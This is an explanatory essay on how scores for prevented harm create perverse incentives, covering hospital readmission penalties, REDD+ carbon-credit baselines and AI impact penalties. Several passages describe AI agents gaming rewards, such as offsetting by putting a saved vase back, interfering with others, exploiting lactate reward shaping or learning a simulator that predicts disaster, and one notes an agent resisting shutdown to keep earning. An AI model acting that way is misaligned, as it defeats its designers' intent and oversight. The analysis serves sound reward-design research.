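Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. The programme covered the whole country at once, so there is no similar group of hospitals outside it for comparison. Anyone who simply compares mortality before and after the programme will attribute to it a rise that had begun earlier. Fonarow and colleagues assumed that heart-failure mortality, which had fallen for a decade before the programme, would have kept falling and reached 6.6% in 2014 instead of the actual 9.2%. Their more cautious estimate of 5,008 extra deaths that year assumes only that the rate would have stayed at its 2008 level. Khera and colleagues' finding that the rise began by 2007 counts against both assumptions.

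The two large studies' results for heart failure are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues found that mortality after discharge rose by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 points a month between the announcement and the start of the penalties. The extra 0.006 points a month adds up to 0.18 points over those 30 months, close to the extra 0.22 points that Wadhera and colleagues found by a different method. But the uncertainty range for Khera and colleagues' estimate runs from a small fall to a rise of 0.45 points, so they couldn't distinguish it from no change. For pneumonia, however, the studies do conflict, since Khera and colleagues found that the rise paused after the announcement.

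The results also depend on whether the counting period starts at discharge or at admission. Deaths inside hospitals were falling throughout this period, and some patients who would once have died in hospital may instead have died at home after discharge. That would raise deaths after discharge without anyone dying sooner. To allow for this, Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, wherever they happened. On that measure, the start of the penalties was not associated with a significant rise in deaths for any condition, although their announcement was associated with a significant rise among heart failure patients.

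Hospitals may also have been admitting sicker people. If doctors began treating milder cases in emergency departments and observation units, the patients they did admit would be more likely to die, and insurance records might not show why. Greater use of hospices could have moved deaths out of hospitals, but Wadhera and colleagues got similar results after excluding hospice patients.

An earlier study by Dharmarajan and colleagues found that hospitals that cut readmissions more also tended to have slightly larger falls in mortality, which seemed reassuring. Fonarow and colleagues object that this compares hospitals with each other, although the policy put all of them under pressure. A hospital that tried to cut readmissions and failed might have harmed its patients too.

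Heart-failure patients were clearly dying more often after discharge while fewer were being readmitted, but how much the penalties contributed is still unsettled. These studies count deaths, so they can't show anyone's motives. Fonarow and colleagues worried that pressure to improve their readmission figures might have led hospitals to delay necessary readmissions past day 30. If so, hospitals could have been acting out of ordinary caution about readmitting people, without anyone wanting a patient to die.

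### Fixing the list of people

The clinic's sponsor could write down the names of all 100 patients on 1 January and score the clinic on those people, whether or not they are still its patients in December. Removing patients from its list then gains the clinic nothing, because the five who fall ill still count.

A fixed list still rewards killing if the score counts illnesses. Killing the five patients leaves five illnesses among the original 100, a rate of 5%, which is the same score as treating them. The sponsor has to count something that a dead patient can't have. Counting patients who get through the year alive and without illness gives 90 if the clinic does nothing, 95 if it treats the five and 90 if it kills them. That removes the reward for killing, but leaves the clinic indifferent between killing the five and letting them fall ill. Counting healthy life-years on the fixed list gives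 95, 97.5 and 92.5. Killing then scores worse than doing nothing, because a patient who is ill for half the year still adds half a healthy life-year.

The list works only if someone follows up with everyone on it, including people who have moved, changed doctors or stopped answering letters. It can also leave people out from the start. University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* describes a study of readmission penalties that were calculated only from patients in traditional Medicare, leaving out those in Medicare Advantage, its privately run alternative. Hospitals in areas where many people had the private plans got inflated penalties. A clinic that knows when the list will close can refuse risky patients before then.

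A reward based on a fixed list of people gives no incentive to protect anyone who arrives later. If a town pays a lifeguard to protect the swimmers who are on its beach at nine in the morning, the lifeguard earns nothing for saving someone who arrives at noon. The town could add each swimmer to the list on arrival, as long as it pays only for how swimmers fare after that, not for how many there are. Otherwise the lifeguard could make up for a drowning by inviting two more people to swim.

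Children born after the list closes are harder to account for. A score that ignores them gives an agent no reason to avoid poisoning the water they will drink. If the score adds up their healthy years, the agent can make up for deaths by encouraging births, and if it only subtracts their illnesses, the agent scores higher if they are never born. A designer could start a new list for each year's newborns and reward the agent for the share who reach the age of five, giving each year equal weight however many are born. This gives no credit for extra births, but the share would still rise if parents with a high risk of having a sick child had none. It is probably safest to give the agent no influence over who has children, because none of these scores makes it indifferent to who does.

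### Charging for exits and deaths

Following everyone is expensive, so a sponsor may instead treat anyone who leaves the list as a loss. If an exit counts as much as an illness, killing or striking off the five patients produces five illnesses and five exits, for a total of ten, the same as doing nothing. If those five each had only a 50% chance of falling ill, removing them would make the total worse, because it would take away 2.5 expected illnesses and add five exits.

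But people also leave for good reasons, such as recovering, moving house or finding a better doctor. Under this rule the clinic is penalized for each of them, so it has a reason to make leaving difficult. A lifeguard who lost a point for every swimmer who went home would want to keep tired people in the water. The rule suits settings where people seldom leave by choice, such as a prison or a one-month drug trial. Elsewhere the sponsor needs a category of approved exits, and someone other than the agent has to approve them.

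A narrower fix is to penalize deaths as well as the target harm. Medical researchers call a measure that counts both a combined endpoint. Medicare could have counted every patient who was readmitted or died within 30 days. Khera and colleagues' unadjusted rates for 2006 and 2014 give a rough idea of the difference.

| Condition | Readmitted | Died after discharge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.9% → 16.0% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 26.3% → 23.0% |
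| Heart failure | 23.0% → 21.4% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 30.4% → 30.6% |
| Pneumonia | 17.4% → 16.5% | 7.6% → 8.6% | 25.0% → 25.1% |

The readmission rate improved for all three conditions, but the sum improved only for heart attacks. A hospital scored on the sum would have got no credit for its heart-failure patients, whatever the reason for the extra deaths. The sums are not adjusted for patients becoming sicker, and they are slightly too high because they count twice any patient who was readmitted and then died.

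Adding the two rates counts a death as no worse than a readmission. If a patient is certain to be readmitted, the score is the same whether they return or die, and if it counted each readmission separately, a death could improve it. The penalty for a death must therefore exceed the combined penalty for all the other harms that the same person could suffer during the scoring period.

Even a large penalty for each death may fail over a long period, because everybody dies eventually. Suppose a program loses 1 point for each illness and 50 for each death, doesn't discount future points, and runs for as long as its patients live. It will lose 50 points for each patient sooner or later. Killing a patient today brings that loss forward without increasing it, and avoids the points the program would have lost for the patient's later illnesses. The program needs to lose points for each year of life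 that a patient misses. A penalty per death can't do this, but giving points for each day a patient is alive can, as long as a day of illness still earns more than zero.

### Paying for survival at a set date

It is easier to check once whether each person on a fixed list is alive than to record every day of their lives. Death certificates make the result hard to dispute, and the agent loses payment if someone dies before the check.

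Counting on a fixed date creates a new problem. If the clinic earns a point for each patient alive on 31 December, it has no stake in what happens to them afterwards. It might choose a treatment that keeps a patient alive until then but ruins her heart, or keep a dying man on machines for a week longer than he wanted. Readmission penalties that stop at day 30 have the same problem. A sponsor can check again after one year and five years, although the payment then arrives long after the work. It could also pick the date at random and keep it secret, so that any day might count. Neither method measures health, since a patient in a coma still counts as alive.

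Researchers already use survival to train programs that recommend treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. In its training data, the program gained 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. Nothing in this reward favours removing a patient, because a death scores 200 points lower than a survival and the program gets no credit for a dead patient's normal temperature. But a patient who dies on day 91 still earns the full 100 points, as does one who survives with badly damaged kidneys.

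A 2017 system by Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues used reward shaping, which added smaller rewards along the way to a final gain or loss of 15 points. One of these depended on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. At each step the program received −2 × tanh(change in lactate), where tanh is a function that levels off near 1 for large changes. Because it levels off, the penalty for a rise in lactate and the rewards for an equal fall may not cancel. If lactate jumps by 4 units in one step, the program loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, the program gains 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the program is about 4 points ahead. A program that can only choose doses may be unable to produce this pattern, but the same reward would give a more capable agent an incentive to make patients worse quickly and then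 better slowly. A potential-based reward for lactate would avoid this.

More recent work has addressed narrower decisions. In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used 3,608 patients' records to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. They then tested the rule on records from other US hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower where doctors had acted as the rule would have, though those doctors may have differed in other ways too. Death in hospital is a convenient outcome because the hospital's own records contain it, but a patient who goes home and dies the next day is counted as a survivor. Anyone who turned it into a target would need to keep following patients after they left.

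## Choosing what prevention is measured against

A sponsor who pays for prevented deaths can follow patients for years to count how many died, but must also estimate how many would have died without the intervention. That estimate is the baseline, B, in S = B − R, and raising it by one increases S as much as preventing one death. Raising the baseline is usually easier, because the agent only has to influence a forecast.

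If three forecasting methods are all defensible, the agent can, without lying, use whichever predicts the most harm. Credits for avoided deforestation are good for studying this because satellites record forest loss everywhere and researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened in similar forests.

### How a forest earns credits

REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation) is a way of paying people to keep tropical forests standing. A voluntary REDD+ project looks after one forest, for instance by paying for patrols or helping local people farm without clearing more land. It sells a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air, and buyers set the credits against their own emissions. The number of credits is roughly

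(forecast clearing − actual clearing) × carbon dioxide per hectare,

minus a deduction if the project has pushed the clearing somewhere else.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers made the forecast under the older rules of Verra, the main certifier. A developer picked a reference area that was supposed to face similar threats, measured how fast people had cleared it, and projected that rate forward with an average, a trend line or a more complicated model. Verra had approved several methods, one of which didn't specify how similar the reference area had to be. The forecast typically stood for ten years.

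Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares and forecasts that people would otherwise clear 1,000 hectares a year, but they clear only 300. At 400 tonnes per hectare, the project earns 700 × 400 = 280,000 credits. If people would have cleared only 400 hectares without the project, it prevented 40,000 tonnes of emissions, and the other 240,000 credits let its customers emit 240,000 tonnes that it did not offset.

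### Checking the forecasts against similar forests

In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues tested 12 projects using synthetic control. For each project, they looked for a weighted combination of other rural properties whose past clearing matched the project's. They then used the later clearing in that combination to estimate how much clearing would have happened without the project.

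Suppose a project's forest was losing 0.5% a year. Property A was losing 0.3% and property B 0.8%, so a blend of 60% A and 40% B was also losing 0.5%. After the project starts, A loses 0.2% a year and B loses 0.45%, so the blend loses 0.3%. If the project's forest loses 0.25%, the project is saving 0.05% a year. A developer who had projected the old rate forward would claim 0.25%, five times as much.

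Clearing was consistently lower than in the blend at four of the 12 projects. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, West and colleagues ran the same calculation on properties that had no project. Only one project, Maísa, had a gap that stood out from those, and nearly 40% of its 50,000 credits may still have matched no real saving. Every project that predicted clearing by extending past trends had overestimated it.

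The developers may have been honest. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell steeply between 2004 and 2012 as the government cracked down on it, so forecasts based on earlier years were bound to be too high. The developers claimed credit for reductions that the government had brought about.

That explanation works less well elsewhere. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, studied 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. None of these countries had a national fall in clearing like Brazil's. Six of the 26 sites with usable controls had less clearing than their controls. Even in Peru, where projects did best, the average project prevented about 686 hectares of clearing a year, while the average baseline assumed that 3,661 hectares would be cleared.

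For the 18 projects with enough public data on their baselines, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. When West and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the forest clearing in the control areas, 5.5 million credits (6.2%) remained. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset emissions.

West and colleagues suggest that developers may have forecast poorly, that the ten-year freeze may have kept bad forecasts in place, and that some developers may have inflated their baselines on purpose. Even if every error were honest and developers guessed too high as often as too low, most credits would come from baselines that were too high, because developers who guess too high have more credits to sell.

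### Verra's objections

*A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), by the certifier Verra, objects to the version of the study published in *Science*, which counts eight successful sites instead of six. It points out that the study covered only about a quarter of the registered projects. The controls were circles of land scattered across whole countries, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from the project. Some projects in Colombia's Pacific forests had controls in the Amazon or the Andes, and two projects had a single circle each. Verra also says the matching ignored local causes of clearing, such as farming practices and access to markets, and that the global satellite map used in the study is unreliable in many types of forest.

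Verra's most general complaint is that researchers who choose the controls can steer the result as easily as developers who choose a reference area. This is right in principle and a good reason to fix the matching rules in advance, although researchers have no credits to sell and so lack the developers' financial motive to steer the result.

Two papers from 2026 tested the more specific objections. Swinfield and colleagues compared a global forest map with the developers' own maps inside 36 projects. The global map showed a median of 0.26% of forest cleared a year, against 0.17% on the developers' maps. Under a narrower definition of deforestation, the difference was no longer significant. The global map differs from the one West and colleagues used in 2023, but studies using either one found that projects received too many credits.

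Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong an overlooked local cause would have to be to justify the developers' claims. The strongest cause they could measure was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town. At 23 projects with comparable figures, developers claimed 3.9 times as much avoided clearing as the researchers estimated, although the developers of five projects claimed too little. An overlooked cause as strong as accessibility would justify the claims at another five projects. A cause three times as strong would still leave inflated claims at six.

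Swinfield and colleagues also combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had reduced clearing, but the 44 together had claimed 10.7 times more than they achieved. The typical project had claimed about four times too much. The combined figure is higher because a few of the largest sellers had the most inflated forecasts, as one would expect if high forecasts produce more credits. The two 2026 papers share four authors, including Swinfield and Guizar-Coutiño, so they are not fully independent. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, found similarly mixed results for 52 projects in 12 countries.

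The inflation came partly from the reference areas, which were easier to reach and had already lost more of their forest than the projects had. During the project years, the reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% for the researchers' controls, although with only 17 projects this difference could be due to chance. The forecasting models probably added even more. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved method, or the same method with different settings, would have given a more believable forecast.

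The projects often did some good. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* found 47% less deforestation in 40 projects than on matched land, although the reduction was small in absolute terms. A bad baseline can exaggerate prevention, but it can also hide real prevention, because buyers can no longer tell which projects work.

### The rules in 2026

Verra released VM0048 in November 2023 to replace the old methods. As Verra's *REDD has never been easy* explains, expert organisations engaged by Verra measure how much forest a whole country or state lost over ten years, and assume that the average rate will hold for the next six. They then map the risk of clearing, and each project gets a share of the expected total based on the risk at its location. Developers no longer choose a reference area, and their forecasts can't add up to more clearing than Verra expects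 in the whole region.

Verra's *Activity data availability* lists final data for nine countries, states or provinces as of 1 May 2026. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, estimates that 15 established projects in Brazil would get about 40% fewer credits on average. That cut may be about right for those projects, since the new maps agree closely with Calyx's own. But a project that used to claim four times what it saved would still claim 2.4 times what it saved after a 40% cut.

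The new rules still have weaknesses. A ten-year average is too high wherever clearing is already falling, which is the mistake West and colleagues found in Brazil. Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure the clearing in their own forests. They could also delay coming under the new rules by filing for verification early. Of nine projects with pending requests in Peru and three Brazilian states, Calyx expected only three to use the new maps.

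Verra's forecast for the Brazilian state of Pará covers 2019 to 2024, but the data became available in June 2025. A developer who can still decide whether to claim credits for those years already knows how much forest disappeared.

Governments can also run a programme for a whole region. Verra approved its first such programme in June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme* (2026). Swinfield and colleagues warn that governments may join when they expect clearing to fall anyway. The prospect of joining might also encourage people to clear more forest beforehand, which would raise the average.

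They would prefer Verra to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar land over the same period. Verra already does something similar for managed forests. In December 2025, it announced 18,326 credits for a project in the Appalachian Mountains under a method that takes its baseline from continuously monitored forest plots (Verra, 2025). As West and colleagues noted in 2020, the drawback is that a developer can't know in advance how many credits a given amount of protection will earn, which makes it harder to raise money for patrols.

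### Penalising an agent for changing the world

AI researchers need a baseline for a different reason. A robot that carries a box across a room might break a vase on the way, and its designer can't list everything it shouldn't break. The designer can instead subtract a penalty for changing the world:

task reward − β × (distance from the baseline).

The baseline is now a state of the world instead of a number of deaths, and β sets how heavily changes count. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019) compares three baselines.

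They measured distance in several ways. Their own proposal, relative reachability, gives each state a value of 1 if the agent is already there, and multiplies that value by a number such as 0.99 for each step the agent would need to get there. The distance is the average loss in these values compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase makes the distance large because the value of every state with an intact vase drops to 0.

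The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It penalizes the agent for every change, including those other people make. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square and doesn't need the dish to get there. But once the person eats the sushi, the agent can't return to any state in which the dish is whole, so it can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A lifeguard robot with this penalty might stop swimmers from going home, because their leaving would count as a change.

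The designer can avoid interference by comparing the world with one in which the agent never acts. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to prevent something. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so leaving it intact counts as a departure from the baseline and is penalized. The agent can collect the points and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, which is called offsetting.

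Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact, and 15 steps remain after the agent lifts it off. Leaving it off earns 50 − 15 = 35 points, while putting it back after one step earns 49. Under the same scoring, a robot that earned points for pulling drowning people out of the sea could have a reason to throw them back in.

The third baseline, recomputed at each step, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in that step alone. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, in the same step that earns the 50 points. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase off the belt, so the baseline also contains an intact vase. The agent has no remaining penalty to escape, and putting the vase back would count as a new change.

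### The vase and sushi experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning program in each world for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that the best behaviour scores 1 and the failure each world was built to reveal scores 0.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with two of the three distance measures | Good |
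| Agent never acts | Close to 1 | 0 with several penalties |
| Agent skips its last action | Close to 1 | Good |

The agent with no penalty did well in both worlds, so the penalties caused the interference and the offsetting. A penalty helped in a third world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Without one, the agent scored 0 because it pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The relative reachability penalty brought the score close to 1 with all three baselines.

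The exceptions in the table depend on how the penalty measures distance. One measure considers only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. In the sushi world, the agent can never return to its starting state, so this penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to touch the dish. In the vase world, some penalties with the never-acting baseline applied only to states that the agent could no longer reach. Saving the vase added no penalty because the agent could always break it later, so the agent left the saved vase alone.

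These are old results from tiny grids, and the program had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if it did nothing, which no designer has for a beach or a hospital. But Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each penalty, and the bad combinations still scored 0, so the failures weren't due to a careless choice of β.

### Harm that arrives later

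A baseline that skips only the agent's last action can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it later breaks. Just after the agent puts it there, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks, skipping the agent's latest action would not have saved it, because it was already on the belt. The agent is therefore never penalized for the broken vase.

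To catch this, the designer simulates both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compares their whole futures. Each future gets a discounted average value,

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where Vₖ is the value of the simulated state k steps ahead. Let V be 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, with γ at 0.9. If the vase will break in two steps, its future is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 if the agent had left it alone. The agent therefore pays for a loss of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

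This creates another problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that goes out to the shop. The agent has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The forward simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the penalty. Once the agent is outside, the door stays open and the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for letting that happen. With the never-acting baseline, the vase stays intact in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

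Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that some undoing is desirable. An agent should undo the side effects of the steps it took to finish a task, such as the open door, but not the task's intended result, such as the rescued vase. The last-action baseline discourages both kinds of undoing, while the never-acting baseline encourages both. If a lifeguard robot knocked a swimmer off the pier while running to a rescue, the last-action penalty would apply once, for the fall, and give the robot no further reason to pull the swimmer out.

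Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it is dangerous. If an agent driving a car lets go of the wheel, the car will probably crash, and almost anything looks acceptable compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues made this point in 2018 with the example of spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a robot stops halfway through rescuing a swimmer, the swimmer drowns, so breaking the swimmer's arm during the rescue wouldn't look like harm.

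### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose giving the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it, so it loses part of the bonus. The designer doesn't have to say which task will come next, because the method samples from possible goals, giving each an equal chance.

On its own, this bonus causes interference again, because an agent that might need the sushi later has a reason to take it from the person about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that does nothing during the current task. If the real agent would need n steps to reach a future goal and the idle one would need n′, the reward for that goal is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. Suppose the idle agent could reach the flower vase in three steps. The real agent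 gets γ³ if it can reach the vase in three steps or fewer, γ⁵ if it needs five, and nothing if it has broken the vase. If the person has eaten the sushi in the idle agent's world, the real agent gets nothing for any goal that involves the sushi, whatever it does.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere. They also tested it in five small grids. An exact version avoided both interference and side effects in the four grids where they could run it. It needed too much memory for the fifth, so they used a neural network to estimate the bonus there. The network version was less reliable and still caused about one side effect per episode in that grid, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

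None of the five grids tests for offsetting. One contains a vase, but it stands in the agent's path instead of on a conveyor belt. In worlds without chance events, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acting baseline, so it probably has the same weakness.

Lindner and colleagues describe a proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. An agent that earned points for every step the vase stayed safe would have no reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real damage, and that many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

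A prevented-harm score can avoid some of this by counting harm instead of change. Rescuing a swimmer changes what would have happened had the agent never acted, but for the better, so a score that subtracts only deaths gives the agent no reason to undo the rescue. However, the designer then has to specify which changes are harmful, a step that impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

### Setting the baseline

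Anyone who earns more when the baseline is high should have no say in setting it. Under the old forest rules, both developers and certifiers had a financial interest in more credits. The data providers for VM0048 have no direct stake, although Verra still engages them. An agent that can't choose the baseline itself may still gain by choosing among approved methods or deciding when to file. If a town lets its lifeguards choose between two forecasting formulas, it should expect them to take the one that gives the higher baseline. If it lets them withdraw in August, it should expect only those who are ahead to stay and be paid.

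A sponsor should choose the method for setting the baseline before the work starts, but can collect some of the data later. If a town uses a spring forecast of two drownings as its baseline, the lifeguards may earn a point because it rained all summer. The town could instead choose ten similar beaches in the spring and, in the autumn, use that summer's drowning rate at those beaches as the baseline, so that the weather affects both the baseline and the town's own count. A sponsor who has to use past records should take them from years when nobody knew they would count, since some HFC-23 factories may have raised their emissions in the years used to set their ceilings.

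The agent may also be able to change the baseline while it works. West and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone could damage the comparison forests on purpose to make a project look better. A project can also cause this damage by accident. Suppose it drives loggers out of its forest and into its only comparison forest, which is the same size, and they clear 100 hectares there instead. The project's own clearing falls by 100 hectares and its baseline rises by 100, so it gets credit for 200 hectares without saving any. Comparison sites should therefore be numerous, far away and preferably unknown to the agent.

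The three AI baselines differ in the same respect. Suppose a town bases a lifeguard's pay on expected deaths under the baseline minus expected deaths as things stand, adding money when the difference is positive and deducting it when the difference is negative.

| What the lifeguard does | Starting state | She never acts | She skips her last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues a swimmer who got into trouble unaided | 0 | 1 | 1 |
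| Pushes a swimmer in and rescues him | 0 | 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Pushes a swimmer in and lets him drown | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ignores a swimmer who got into trouble unaided | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, she earns nothing for rescuing a swimmer she didn't push, though she is penalized for ignoring one. The last-action column works only if the town sees the push. If the town misses it, she gets a point for the rescue, as she would with any baseline set after the push.

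A program also needs a simulator that predicts what would happen if the program did nothing. If the program itself learns this simulator and is rewarded more when the predicted harm is high, training could favour a simulator that predicts disaster whenever the program is idle. It is safer to train the simulator separately, on records of what happened while the program was switched off, and to prevent the program from altering it.

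## Deciding which harms to charge to the agent

After setting a baseline, the designer must decide whether to penalize the agent for all harm that occurs or only for harm the agent causes.

Suppose a rescue robot is driving to a beach where the tide is about to drown five people. The only route is a narrow track, and a man on it can't get out of the way in time. If the score subtracts a point for every death, the robot gets −1 for running him over and −5 for stopping, so it runs him over. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss a version with a human driver, which they take from the philosopher Philippa Foot. They report that most people think it would be wrong to drive on.

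If the robot loses a point only for each death it causes, it scores 0 for stopping and −1 for driving on. But it also scores 0 if the track is clear and it never leaves the garage. The designer then has to reward rescues separately and define what counts as causing a death.

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the difference between doing harm and allowing it does not matter to potential victims in the way it would need to. A comment on the post defends the distinction on practical grounds, because people can easily create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing somebody else. This is probably the better reason for a designer to keep the distinction, since a score exists to influence what the agent does.

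### Three scores for whole histories

Yun and colleagues tried to build responsibility into the robot nanny's score by rating whole histories instead of single states. Their *mean* score averages the values of all states in a history. Their *blame* score sums the negative values, except the opening state's, and divides the total by the number of negative states, including the opening one. A third score, here called *repetition-discounted blame*, also divides each negative value by the number of times that state has occurred so far.

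Each history below starts with the child already in the water, which counts −0.2.

| What the robot does | Mean | Blame | Repetition-discounted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the child | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the child, pushes it in, rescues it again | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Goes home and leaves the child in the water | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The mean gives the robot the same score whether or not it pushes the child back in. Both blame scores penalise the push. The −0.1 comes from dividing the −0.2 for the child's second time in the water by the two negative states, and the discount for repetition halves it again. Both scores also give the robot a reason not to walk away, but neither rewards it for pulling the child out, because a rescue scores 0, no more than the opening state.

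Because of the discount for repetition, a robot that has pushed the child in twice even improves its score by doing it again. By the paper's formula, two pushes after the first rescue bring the score to −0.056, and three bring it to −0.054. Yun and colleagues list this score among those that later events can never improve, but under their formula the third push does improve it. This happens because the formula divides by the number of bad states, which reduces the weight of each one. A plain sum would penalize every push by 0.2.

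None of the three scores has all the properties Yun and colleagues wanted. The mean lets later good states make up for earlier bad ones. The blame score does not guarantee that repeating a sequence has less effect each time. All three fail a requirement that successive losses should grow. Some of the requirements also conflict, since under one a history with a single state should score 0, and under another it should score whatever that state is worth.

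A more basic weakness is that the formulas consider only states, not actions. The robot is charged the same whether a child slips back into the water or the robot pushes the child in. Yun and colleagues recognise that blame also involves causation, permission and, perhaps most of all, intention. They point to other work that measures **blameworthiness** by the probability with which someone could have prevented the harm. On this measure, a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer she had a 70% chance of saving might be charged 0.7 of a death, and one who was too far away to help would be charged nothing.

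Blame usually depends on what the agent knew, and an agent penalized only for harms it foresaw has a reason not to look for possible harms. Whether the agent caused harm doesn't depend on what it knew. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a very rare allergic reaction to a sensible prescription. The doctor harmed the patient, although few people would blame her.

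### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* defines the harm an action does by asking how much better off the person would have been under the default action. If U is the person's well-being, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, U under the default − U under the action).

The maximum keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others. The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total (60% + 20%). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so both treatments get the same score if it is based on the number of survivors.

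If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because it never makes a patient worse off. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1. The paper subtracts this harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the ordinary score. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

A trial would not reveal the harm of 0.1. Both treatments would show 80 survivors in every 100 patients, against 50 without treatment. Those figures are compatible with either treatment killing anywhere from 0 to 20 people who would have lived without it. To get 0.1, the designer has to know how each treatment works and assume that an allergy to treatment 2 is unrelated to the ability to recover without help. Every score that penalizes caused harm has this problem, because it depends on Holland's missing outcome.

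Medical statisticians disagree about whether to give extra weight to the chance that a treatment kills someone who would have recovered without it. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a debate in which Mueller and Pearl favor the extra weight, while Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive.

### Why a fixed price list isn't enough

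A designer might try to avoid all this by setting a penalty of 1 for a death after treatment 1 and 1.5 for a death after treatment 2. These penalties work for these patients but fail in a population where the treatments' effects are swapped, so that treatment 1 kills a fifth of patients and treatment 2 kills nobody. Survival is still 80% for both treatments, so the program keeps choosing treatment 1, even after retraining on the new survival figures.

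*Counterfactual harm* proves that this problem is general. An action is strictly harmful if some other action is at least as good for the person on average and does less harm. If the person's preferences depend on the outcome under the default action and at least two other actions, then any objective based only on the situation, the action and the outcome can favour a strictly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An agent that maximises the harm-penalised score never chooses a strictly harmful action, for any λ above 0.

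The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that one is likely. The harm-penalised agent also needs a correct causal model of the new situation, which may be as hard to get as a new price list.

Penalising risk cannot replace penalising harm either. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it for $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough takes the $10, but one that penalises variation never does. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it instead, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them.

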